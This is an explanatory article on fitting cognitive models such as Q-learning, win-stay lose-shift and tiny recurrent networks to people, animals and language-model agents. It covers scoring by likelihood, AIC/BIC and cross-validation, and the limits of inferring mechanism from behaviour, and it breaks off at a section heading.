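# Fitting cognitive models to agents: predictive accuracy, behavioural fit and the limits of inference from behaviour

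## How a cognitive model is fitted to an agent and scored

A cognitive model is a set of equations that describes how an agent might turn experience into choices. An agent is anything that picks actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, an animal, a trained neural network or a language model. The equations contain a few numbers that are not fixed in advance, called free parameters. Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that bring its output closest to the choices the agent made. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long fitted such models to people and animals, and researchers now fit them to artificial agents too.

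Researchers fit a cognitive model to an agent to learn what they can about how it decides from a record of what it saw, did and received. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a hypothesis about this decision process, which the experimenter never observes directly.

### The two-armed bandit and Q-learning

The usual small example is the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out with different probabilities. The player has to learn the probabilities by playing. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version to teach the method in which one machine pays on 20% of plays, the other pays on 80%, and the player gets 1,000 plays.

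A very common model of such a player keeps one number per machine, the machine's value Q, which serves as a running estimate of what that machine pays. After each play the model adjusts the value of the machine it chose and leaves the other alone:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. Computer scientists developed a similar rule, Q-learning, for artificial agents, and modellers often use that name for the bandit model too. Neuroscientists connected the two lines of work towards the end of the century, when they found that dopamine activity in monkeys followed a prediction error much like the one in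 the algorithms (Collins, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The learning rate, α, determines how quickly past rewards lose their influence on Q. The rule gives the latest reward a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. At α = 0.5 the weights are a half, a quarter and an eighth, so rewards more than a few plays old have little effect. At α = 0.1 the weights shrink slowly, and Q behaves like an average over many plays. The best rate depends on the machines. In simulations for ALPN Lab's *Fundamentals of cognitive modeling and reinforcement learning*, a learner facing fixed 80:20 odds did best with α around 0.18, choosing correctly about 85% of the time. A higher rate is better when the odds reverse often.

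Values alone do not produce a choice. For that the model needs a second equation, most often the softmax rule:

P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

The parameter β, the inverse temperature, controls how strictly choices follow values. Suppose A leads B by 0.5. With β = 0 the model picks each machine half the time. With β = 2 it picks A with probability 0.73, and with β = 10 it picks A more than 99% of the time. Softmax is one assumption about where the randomness in behaviour comes from. Ostwald and colleagues built bandit models on a different assumption, in which the agent always decides on the option it values most, and a separate error process sometimes turns that decision into a different action.

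Q-learning is model-free, which means it learns the value of actions directly from reward, without a model of what each action leads to. Model-based planning learns such a model and uses it to choose actions. Collins gives the example of a diner who knows the prices, quality and bus fare for two restaurants and can use them to choose without relying on past visits. In a plain bandit task, each action leads straight to its reward, so the distinction barely applies. Researchers who want to separate the two use tasks with a stage between action and reward, such as the two-step task.

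### Fitting the model to four choices

For example, an agent might play A three times and then B, winning on the first two plays and getting nothing on the third. In this example, α = 0.5, β = 2, and the values of A and B both start at 0.

| Play | Q_A before the play | Q_B before the play | Agent's choice | Probability the model gave that choice | Minus its log | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
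| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | A | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | A | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | B | 0.32 | 1.14 | not needed |

On play 1 the values are equal, so the model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The first win moves Q_A halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5, and the second moves it halfway to 1 again, to 0.75. The miss on play 3 halves it to 0.375. The model still gives A the higher probability on play 4, but the agent switches to B.

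Multiplying the four probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence under the model, about 0.096, compared with 0.0625 for random guessing. With hundreds of choices, the product becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so modellers add up the logarithms of the probabilities and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and a lower value means a better fit. Here the NLL is 2.34, a mean of 0.59 per choice, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

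We don't yet know whether 0.5 and 2 were good settings. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, varies the parameters to minimise the NLL.

| α | β | Play 2 | Play 3 | Play 4 | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The switch to B on play 4 added the most to the NLL. A higher α makes the switch less surprising, because the miss on play 3 then removes more of A's value. At α = 1 the miss removes all of it, and the model is indifferent between A and B on play 4. Raising β then improves the predictions for plays 2 and 3 without affecting the one for play 4, so β can grow without limit as the mean NLL falls towards 0.35. The best value of β therefore depends on α. If α had stayed at 0.5, β would barely have moved (its best value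 is about 2.1), because any improvement on the two repeats would have made the prediction for the switch worse.

Wilson and Collins point out that a solution at the edge of the allowed range is often a warning sign. Here, four choices are too few to estimate two parameters reliably. Larger data sets help, but modellers still check the procedure with parameter recovery, in which they simulate data from known parameter values and see whether fitting returns those values.

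The search can also miss the best fit. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, showed that the fitting problem is not convex for a family of these models in which the value of an unplayed machine fades. A program that keeps moving downhill can therefore stop in a dip that is not the lowest one, and the time needed to guarantee the best fit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their method solves a relaxed, convex version instead. More commonly, researchers restart the search from many random points and keep the best result.

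Fitting cannot make a model produce behaviour that its equations rule out. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) gave a bandit task with rare rewards to 101 people, some healthy and some with unipolar or bipolar depression. The healthy participants and those with unipolar depression were *less* likely to repeat an action just after it was rewarded. In basic Q-learning, a reward raises the action's value and so the chance of repeating it, whatever α and β are. The fitting program still returned a best α and a best β. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process behind the data, and the fitted values alone do not reveal this.

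### What each score rewards

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when a model gives high probability to what the agent did, and it rises steeply for confident mistakes. If the agent makes a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, that choice adds 4.6 to the NLL. It would add only 0.69 if the model had given it a probability of 0.5, as a coin flip between two options does.

The share of choices predicted is a cruder measure that counts how often the agent took the option the model favoured. In the worked example, with the original settings, the model is right on plays 2 and 3, wrong on play 4 and tied on play 1. A model that always gives the chosen option a probability of 0.51 scores as well as one that always gives it 0.99, which is why Dezfouli and colleagues reported both measures but based their comparison on the logarithmic one. The share is easy to read, though,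 and is still in use. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used a version that allows for ties to score two simple models on groups of language-model agents trying to settle on shared conventions. The model that predicted each choice from the partners' recent behaviour did better over most of the 1,000 rounds than the one that used the agent's own recent payoffs.

McFadden's pseudo-R² rescales the NLL against a baseline, here a model that guesses:

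pseudo-R² = 1 − (NLL of the model / NLL of guessing)

A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than guessing, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. The worked example gives 1 − 2.34/2.77, or 0.15. The rescaling makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of options, but the result is not a percentage of behaviour explained. If an agent chooses randomly between two machines, picking one of them 80% of the time, even the exactly correct model scores only about 0.28. Nobody knows in advance how random a real agent's choices are, so the best possible score is also unknown.

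All of these scores share a weakness when researchers compute them on the same choices they used for fitting: extra parameters almost always improve them. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the agent did. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, deal with this by charging for parameters. With k parameters, T choices and the total NLL at the best fit,

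AIC = 2 × NLL + 2k

BIC = 2 × NLL + k × log T

and lower is better in both. To see them at work, add a rival to the four-play example. The win-stay, lose-shift model repeats an action that paid and switches after one that did not, with a single parameter for the rate of random lapses.

| Model | Parameters | Total NLL at best fit | Pseudo-R² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
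| Q-learning | 2 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 6.77 | 5.55 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 3.39 | 2.77 |

Q-learning halves the NLL of guessing, but once the penalty for its two parameters is added, it only ties with guessing on BIC and scores worse on AIC. Win-stay, lose-shift beats both models because the agent did exactly what that rule prescribes. Four plays are too few to support that conclusion, but the arithmetic is the same for four thousand. AIC adds 2 points per parameter however long the record is. BIC adds 1.4 points per parameter here and 6.9 at 1,000 choices, so on most real data it favours simple models more strongly than AIC does. Because the criteria can disagree, careful modellers run model recovery, in which they simulate data from each candidate and check whether the comparison picks the right one. Even then, the winner is only the best of the models they included.

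Cross-validation tests for overfitting by scoring a model only on choices that were kept out of the fitting. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, cut each animal's record into blocks of about 150 trials and sorted the blocks into ten groups. They used nine groups to fit the models and choose their settings, scored the result on the tenth, and repeated this with each group held out in turn. Dezfouli and colleagues held out a whole person each time, which is a harder test because the model has to predict someone whose choices were not used to fit it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also used held-out participants to score Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices.

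In learning data, each choice depends on the ones before it, so a modeller cannot simply delete a trial from the middle of the sequence. For people who had completed only 150 to 200 trials, Ji-An and colleagues gave the model the full sequence as input but fitted it on about three quarters of the choices, keeping the rest for tuning and testing.

Ji-An and colleagues had another reason to prefer held-out data, because their models were small neural networks, for which a fixed penalty per parameter does not make sense. Their networks with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the classical models had 2 to 10 parameters. At 1,000 choices, the BIC penalty would be about 550 points for 80 weights and about 14 for Q-learning's two parameters. That would be fair if each weight added its own share of flexibility, but many do not. Different combinations of weights can compute the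 same function, so some changes to the weights leave every prediction unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular. Their Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the parameters, has directions in which the likelihood does not respond at all. The derivations of AIC and BIC assume that no such directions exist, and a raw count of weights overstates the network's flexibility. Mathematicians have defined a corrected count, but it is hard to estimate, and Ji-An and colleagues did not try to estimate it.

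They instead matched models on the number of dynamical variables, which are quantities that change from trial to trial, like Q_A and Q_B, whereas α and β stay fixed. A two-unit network and a two-value Q-learner both have two dynamical variables, however many weights it takes to update them.

### Predicting the next choice and running the model alone

Every score above comes from a model given the agent's real history. For play 4, the model's input was the agent's three earlier choices of A and the reward from each. The model's own predictions for those plays did not affect its later inputs. Predictive accuracy, in this strict sense, is how well a model predicts the next choice from the agent's real history up to that point.

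The alternative is to simulate the task with the model making its own choices, according to its own probabilities, and learning from the rewards they produce. With the settings in the worked example, it would choose B first in half of all runs, and its values would then follow a different course from the agent's. Researchers compare patterns of behaviour, such as how quickly the model finds the better machine or how often it repeats a choice after a win, since the model isn't expected to reproduce the agent's exact sequence. Behavioural fit is how closely these patterns match. The literature often calls this procedure "on-policy" (the model makes its own choices) and the previous one "off-policy" (the choices come from elsewhere).

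A model that predicts an agent's choices well from the agent's real history often also reproduces its behaviour when run alone, but not always. In the first case, each prediction is based on what the agent actually did before. In the second, the model builds on its own earlier choices, so small errors can accumulate. Wilson and Collins warn that the results can differ dramatically if the agent took a path that the model would rarely take, so they want modellers to run a winning model alone before interpreting it. A model can also be fitted by running it alone. *Spatial preferences account for inter-animal variability during the continual learning* describes a model of rats that generated all its own choices as it learned. The researchers chose parameters by how well summary statistics of the model's behaviour matched those of the rats, rather than by the likelihood of each choice given the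 rats' own earlier choices.

### Three claims a fit may have to support

People use a good fit to back up three different claims, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another.

The most modest claim to make from a fitted model is about what the agent will do next. Predictive accuracy on held-out choices tests this claim directly, even if the model works differently from the agent internally.

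Researchers may also use a fitted model to claim that an agent shows a particular pattern of behaviour, such as learning at a certain speed or switching after a certain number of losses. The relevant evidence for this claim is behavioural fit, because a model can predict single choices well and still fail to produce the pattern when simulated on its own.

The strongest claim is that the agent itself works this way, keeping values and correcting them by prediction errors. The four plays show how far this claim goes beyond the other two. At its best fit, with α = 1 and a very large β, Q-learning gives the agent's choices probabilities of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A player that keeps no values, repeats any choice that was just rewarded and chooses at random after a miss gives the same four probabilities, so no likelihood score can separate the two on this record. A longer record could separate them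 if, for example, B had been rewarded the last time the agent tried it and the agent then missed on A. The Q-learner would go back to B, while the other player would still choose at random.

The same caution applies to the language-model agents in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. Their choices were easier to predict from their partners' recent choices than from their own payoffs. This is good evidence about what such agents will do next in that game, but much weaker evidence that they hold beliefs about their partners and update those beliefs in the way the cognitive model describes.

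## The case for testing explicit models of the decision process

Many cognitive modellers believe that fitting models to behaviour can reveal how an agent decides, as well as predict what it will do next. They think this requires more than a good fit. A researcher also has to write down several rival explanations as equations, check that the experiment can distinguish them, and test the best-performing model on evidence not used in the fitting.

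Nathaniel Daw's tutorial chapter *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models* (2011) explains the statistical side of this approach. It treats a model as a quantitative hypothesis about what happens from one trial to the next. Such a hypothesis is easier to refute than a verbal one because it has to give a probability to every choice in the record. Each term in the equations represents something, such as a value or a belief about an opponent, so a researcher can remove one term and see whether the predictions get worse.

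Wilson and Collins turned the approach into a procedure in which most of the checks come before data collection. Ostwald and colleagues' version, agentic behavioural modelling, splits each hypothesis into three parts. The task model describes what the experiment does, the agent model describes how the agent reaches a decision, and the data model describes how that decision becomes a recorded action. If a player picks the worse machine on one play in ten, for example, the modeller has to attribute this either to deliberate exploration, which belongs in the agent model, or to pressing the wrong button, which belongs in the data model.

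### Checks before and after fitting

The procedure starts with a task for which the candidate models predict different behaviour. In the two-step task, for example, model-free learning and planning predict different patterns of choice, although some strategies that involve no planning can produce choices that look like planning.

Sometimes no amount of choice data can distinguish two models. In the bandit task that Ostwald and colleagues studied, the two machines' chances of paying out always add up to 100%, for example 70% and 30%. One learner keeps a full probability distribution over those chances and updates it by Bayes' rule. Another keeps a single estimate and corrects it by prediction error, with a learning rate of 1/3 after the first outcome, 1/4 after the second, and so on. Ostwald and colleagues proved that both learners make the same decision after every possible history, so they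 treated them as one candidate for this task.

The next step is to simulate each candidate model on the task. This shows whether the model can do the task and which patterns in the data would count for or against it. The modeller can then use the same simulated data for parameter recovery.

Ostwald and colleagues simulated 60 players with 300 choices each at every setting of their Rescorla-Wagner learner, which has a constant learning rate. Fitting recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well unless the choices were very noisy. Above 0.5, the fitted rate hardly depended on the true one, because this learner always decides on the machine with the higher estimate, and at those rates the latest outcome alone determines which machine that is. Learners with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical decisions, and both play win-stay, lose-shift. A researcher who skipped this check might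 report a fitted rate of 0.8 as the player's true rate.

Model recovery applies the same kind of check to whole models. A confusion matrix records how often the comparison selected each candidate model for data generated by each of the candidates.

A toy case is small enough to calculate exactly. Suppose that a player makes 20 choices, ten after a payout and ten after a miss. The candidates are guessing, win-stay, lose-shift, and a habit of repeating the last choice whatever happened. Each of the two rules has one free parameter, the share of choices that follow it, which can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The simulated players follow their rule 80% of the time, and BIC picks the winner. Out of 1,000 records from each kind of player, the expected counts are:

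| Model that produced the data | BIC picks guessing | BIC picks win-stay, lose-shift | BIC picks repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 888 | 56 | 56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 83 | 908 | 9 |
| Repetition | 83 | 9 | 908 |

BIC rarely confuses the two rules with each other, because they predict different choices after every miss. It more often mistakes a rule-follower for a guesser, and this error becomes much more common with noisier players. If players follow win-stay, lose-shift only 60% of the time, BIC selects guessing in 71% of records and the correct rule in 24%. A confusion matrix is therefore only informative if the simulated players are about as noisy as the real ones. Ostwald and colleagues found the same pattern in their bandit task. Their model comparison recovered both learners at low and moderate noise, but favoured a model that chose at random once slips affected more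 than about 40% of choices.

The columns matter too, because with real data the researcher knows only which model won. If the three kinds of player were equally common and the guessing model won, there would be an 84% chance that the player was guessing.

The modeller fits the candidates to real choices only after that. In the bandit data from 60 people, the Bayesian learner had the best BIC for 44 of them and the Rescorla-Wagner learner for the other 16. To draw a conclusion about a whole group, researchers often report a protected exceedance probability. This estimates how likely a given model is to be the most common in the population, allowing for the possibility that all the models are equally common.

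The last step is to validate the winning model. Ostwald and colleagues simulated each participant using that participant's best model and compared the learning curves. The simulated group chose the better machine more often than the real one in the first few plays and less often after the tenth. About five people had favoured the worse machine early on, which the Bayesian learner would do only by mistake. The model comparison had not revealed this mismatch.

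### A model of human play in four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a much richer task and is probably the best example of what it can do. In the game, an enlarged tic-tac-toe, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so good play requires looking ahead.

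The model begins with a quick judgement of how good a position is for the player:

V = centre term + Σ wᵢ × (player's patterns of type i − opponent's patterns of type i) + noise

The centre term gives more value to pieces near the middle of the board. The patterns are two adjacent pieces with room to grow into four, two separated pieces on an otherwise empty line of four, three pieces with the fourth square free, and a completed four. Each pattern type has its own weight w. Another parameter rescales the pattern weights for the player about to move, because that player can turn three pieces into a win immediately, while the opponent's three can still be blocked.

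The model then refines this judgement with best-first search. It lists the possible moves, values the position after each one, and discards any move whose value falls too far below the best (pruning). Then it extends the line of play that looks best for both sides so far. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.0 and 1.5. The model explores the first and finds three replies for White, leading to positions worth 0.4, 3 or 5 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.4, so the value of Black's first move drops to 0.4 and the search switches to the second. After each step, the model has a fixed probability of stopping. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

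People also make mistakes, and the model has to make similar ones. Before each search, it drops some of the patterns on the board at random and leaves them out of every calculation for that move, so it can miss an immediate win or fail to block one. It also plays a random move at a small lapse rate. The model has ten free parameters in total.

No formula gives the probability of a move under this model, because the dropped patterns, the noise and the length of the search are all hidden. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They ran the model repeatedly on a position until it made the same move as the player, with more attempts giving a lower estimated probability. Fitting one person's games took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

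In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. The fitted model predicted 40.8% of held-out moves exactly, far more than a random choice among the free squares would. The researchers compared it with 22 variants that removed, added or replaced a component, and found that pattern-based values, search and some way of overlooking things were all essential for predicting the moves.

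### Inferring planning depth from moves

A record of moves gives only indirect evidence of how far ahead the player looked. The evidence comes from positions where players who look ahead would choose a different square from players who don't. In one example from van Opheusden and colleagues, the move that looks best at first sight loses. A better move holds the draw, but only a player who works through a forced sequence of ten moves could see why. If a player often finds moves like this, the model fitted to their play will have a low stopping probability, which means it searches for longer.

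The researchers calculated planning depth by running each fitted model ten times on each of the same 5,482 positions and averaging the length of the best line of play when the search stopped. Because the positions are the same for every model, planning depth depends only on the fitted parameters, above all on the stopping probability.

The researchers then followed 30 people over five practice sessions. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and players overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, went up by about 90 points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and better attention for 46, while the pattern weights did not improve. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

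The finding that planning depth increases with expertise is better supported than the absolute depth estimates. The fitted model puts depth at four to six moves, more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimates fell. Moves alone can't determine how early the model should stop, but depth increased with expertise across a range of settings.

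Full parameter recovery would have taken too much computing time, so van Opheusden and colleagues used checks that took less computation. They fitted the same data twice, compared each person's estimates across sessions, and looked at how the other parameters shifted when they removed a component. These checks suggest that the estimates are stable and that planning depth does not simply trade off against the pattern weights. But a stable estimate can still be off by the same amount every time, and only recovery from known values would reveal this, so evidence from outside the fitted moves is more important.

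### Evidence from outside the fitted moves

If planning depth measures how much thinking goes into a move, it should rise when people have more time. In another experiment, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth increased with the limit, but their play did not improve. In the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, an explanation the researchers had not predicted.

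Response times gave a more independent test. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the parameters from moves alone, added the early-stopping rule, and used the resulting search to predict how long each move would take. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with actual response times. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, but a model that only imitated people's moves would make no prediction about response times.

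Eye movements give more direct evidence of the search. The researchers tracked the gaze of ten players and found an average correlation of 0.54 between the squares they looked at and the squares the model visited in its search. Part of this correlation could arise because people look at good squares, which any decent model of the game would pick out. However, squares that the model reached only several moves into its best line, up to seven moves deep, also helped to predict where people looked. The gaze data also supported the idea that players overlook patterns. In examples where a player missed a win or a threat, they had usually not looked at the key square.

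The researchers also ran a kind of Turing test. Thirty observers who knew the game watched 180 clips of play and judged whether each showed people or the model. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips averaged about nine moves, and accuracy rose slowly with clip length, so the model might be easier to tell from people over a whole game.

Finally, 40 people played against a computer and then did two other tasks. The models fitted to these players predicted which of two moves they preferred 58.6% of the time, in positions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The models' estimates of who was winning had a correlation of 0.38 with the players' own. None of these results is strong on its own, but together they are hard to explain unless people do something like the search in the model.

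### Mentalising in language models

In 2026, two groups used the same method to compare people with language models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues studied mentalising, which means working out what others believe and intend and using this to decide what to do. They tested models available in the second half of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken these.

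One of their tasks was the inspection game. An employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee does best by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer opponent that adapted to them. The candidate models differ in how much they represent the opponent:

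- **Reinforcement learning** learns from the employee's own payoffs and ignores the employer.
- **Fictitious play** keeps an estimate P of how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, and updates it after each round: P ← P + η × (what the employer did − P).
- **Influence play** adds a term to that update, weighted by κ, for how the employer will react to the employee's own last choice. With κ = 0 it becomes fictitious play.
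- **Mixed equilibrium** works at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

Influence play fitted both the human players and GPT-5 best, and GPT-5 needed no special prompting. For some of the other language models, the best-fitting cognitive model depended on whether the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. When it did, the best fit changed from reinforcement learning to influence play for GPT-4.1 and to fictitious play for DeepSeek.

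Sohail and colleagues then simulated each winning model on its own and compared the results with the real games:

| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked, real / simulated | Rounds switched, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
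| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1% / 66% | 0.4% / 7% |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | Fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |

Without the extra prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time. The reinforcement learning model predicted those choices better than the other candidates did, but when simulated on its own, it chose to work in more than half of all rounds. Its predictive accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how these two models were choosing. The simulations support the other fits better, although the one for GPT-5 switched too rarely.

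The second task was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. The best model for people was CHASE, in which a player works out how many steps the opponent is reasoning and goes one further. The best model for GPT-5 was ToMk, a related model that uses a simpler rule to track the opponent's level. ToMk's protected exceedance probability was 1.00, but CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before any penalty for complexity. CHASE lost because it has five parameters and ToMk has three. Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent parameter recovery for the winning models in this game. That supports the parameter estimates, but only a confusion matrix would show whether the comparison can tell CHASE and ToMk apart. The researchers then used CHASE, even though it had lost the comparison for GPT-5, to estimate what GPT-5 believed about its opponents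 from trial to trial, so those estimates depend on CHASE's assumptions about how beliefs change.

### Compromise between pairs

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examines how two players with different attitudes to risk settle on a joint choice. Each player picks one of nine locations. Higher locations give larger rewards, but a predator is more likely to attack there. After 120 rounds alone, the players form pairs for 60 rounds, and each pair goes to the midpoint of its two choices. The researchers compared 764 people from an earlier study with 800 agents, all copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold.

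They fitted three models to each player. In one, the player ignores the partner. In another, having a partner shifts the player's own appetite for risk. The third, the other-regarding model, mixes the player's own preference for a location with the preference it expects the partner to have:

value of a location = w × partner's expected preference + (1 − w) × own preference

A player with a social weight w of 0 ignores its partner, and one with a w of 1 goes wherever it expects the partner to go. The full model also allows negative weights, for players that move the opposite way to cancel out the partner's pull.

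The other-regarding model had the best BIC of the three models for 68% of people and 53% of agents. The average w was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. The agents' fits also look less reliable, because the risk parameter was at the top of its allowed range for 29% of agents, compared with 5% of people.

The human figure was originally 90%, but the results released from the earlier study stored the likelihoods of the two losing models under two different schemes. When Okada and colleagues recomputed every participant under a single scheme, the figure fell to 68%, although the choices and the equations had not changed. With the old figure, the gap between people and agents would have been 37 percentage points instead of 15. Model comparison subtracts one likelihood from another, so calculating them inconsistently can look just like a difference in how well the models fit.

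### When the right model is not on the list

The main objection to this approach is that a comparison can rank only the models it includes. For pairs in the compromise study, the other-regarding model ranked first for both people and agents, even though they responded to their partners differently. Okada and colleagues found this difference by checking how players moved from one round to the next. People responded to their partner's previous move, and they adjusted more when the two were further apart. Agents responded only weakly to the distance and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. None of the three models includes this kind of round-to-round adjustment to a partner, so the comparison could not have detected the difference.

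Defenders of model comparison answer that recovery tests and independent data will expose a poor set of candidates. Recovery tests show when the candidates are too alike for the data to separate, as with the learning rates above 0.5. But they can't show that the right model is missing, because the simulated data always come from a model on the list. To detect a missing model, researchers need to compare the winner with something it was not fitted to. This is how Ostwald and colleagues found the people who started with the worse machine, and how Sohail and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not describe players who nearly always shirked.

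The four-in-a-row study has the strongest answer, but it isn't complete. Van Opheusden and colleagues concede that people may use patterns missing from the model, and that growing attention to those patterns could look like deeper planning. They can't rule this out in principle, but they found that stronger players planned deeper in all 22 versions of the model that allowed the comparison. Those versions share most of their parts, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Still, a rival model that used the missing patterns and no search would have to explain both the moves and why people look at squares that matter only several moves later.

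## The case for judging models by predictive accuracy

Researchers who put predictive accuracy first have their own way to detect that a better model is missing from the set they are comparing. They fit a far more flexible model, usually a neural network, to the same choices and use its score on held-out data as the standard. If the network predicts the held-out choices better than every hand-written model does, the choices contain some regularity that none of the hand-written models expresses.

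Modellers typically start from a textbook rule such as Q-learning and, when it fits poorly, add a term for forgetting or for a habit of repeating choices. Ji-An and colleagues argue that this process depends too much on what the researcher happens to think of. A neural network relies less on the researcher's ideas, but its weights are hard to interpret, so accurate predictions alone don't show which regularity the hand-written equations miss.

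### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues dealt with this by making the networks very small. Theirs are recurrent networks, which carry a few numbers from one trial to the next, one per unit. They used a common type called the gated recurrent unit, which updates each number like this:

h ← z × h + (1 − z) × n

Here h is the unit's current activity and n is a proposed new activity. The gate z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old activity to keep. The network computes n and z on every trial from the last action, its outcome and the current activities. A softmax then turns the updated activities into choice probabilities.

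Q-learning has the same form. Its update can be rearranged as Q ← (1 − α) × Q + α × r, which is the network's rule with the gate fixed at 1 − α and the reward as the proposal. The network's gate can change with the outcome and the current preference, so its learning rate can change too, without anyone specifying beforehand how it should.

The researchers fitted a separate network to each animal in three tasks. In reversal learning, two options swap their odds of reward without warning. In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other one, and the states differ in how often they give a reward. The third task works the same way, but also occasionally swaps which state each action usually leads to. The data sets ranged from 15,500 choices by two monkeys to about 230,000 by 17 mice.

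They used nested ten-fold cross-validation, with a second split inside the first. Of the nine groups of trials not reserved for scoring, they used eight to fit the weights and the ninth to choose settings, such as how long to train.

The networks were compared with more than 30 classical models, including Q-learners, planners, Bayesian learners and many variants. In every animal data set, the networks predicted choices better than all the classical models with the same number of dynamical variables. Prediction stopped improving beyond two units for the monkeys and rats, and beyond four for the 17 mice in the third task.

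Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the gains as numerically modest. The networks also had far more free parameters than the classical models, so they were more flexible even with the same number of dynamical variables. The comparison still suggests that the classical models often track about the right number of quantities in these animals but update them in the wrong way.

### Data requirements and recovery

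Because the networks are so flexible, they needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classical models. With less data, the classical models did better. Many animal experiments are that long, but most human experiments aren't.

For shorter records, the researchers first trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with a label for each subject. They then trained a tiny "student" network for one subject to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the recorded choices. A recorded choice shows only which option the subject took, while a teacher's probability of 0.73 also shows how close the decision was, so each trial carries more information. For one representative mouse, a student beat the best classical model of the same dimensionality with 350 trials, whereas a network trained without a teacher needed 3,000. However, a student can also reproduce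 the teacher's errors about that subject.

With this method, Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to data from thousands of people, whose records were much shorter than the animals'. The tasks were a three-option reversal task, a four-option bandit with drifting rewards, and the original human version of the two-stage task. Networks with two to four units again beat the classical models of the same dimensionality, but networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best.

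Because such flexible models might fit any data well, the researchers also fitted networks to the choices of simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesian learners. The networks predicted held-out choices as well as the model that had generated them, and the best network had the same number of dynamical variables as that model. This is good evidence that the training procedure controls overfitting, but weaker evidence that a network would recover a strategy unlike any classical model, since all the simulated agents came from classical families.

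The same result supports using network size to measure the dimensionality of behaviour, which is the smallest number of summaries of the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible. A Bayesian learner in the reversal task needs only one, its belief about which option is currently better, while a two-value Q-learner needs two. For most animals, the estimate was one or two in the simpler tasks and between one and four in the hardest. These estimates depend partly on the amount of data. In some cases extra units made predictions worse, which the researchers attributed to too few trials, so more data might support a higher estimate.

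### Reading a fitted network

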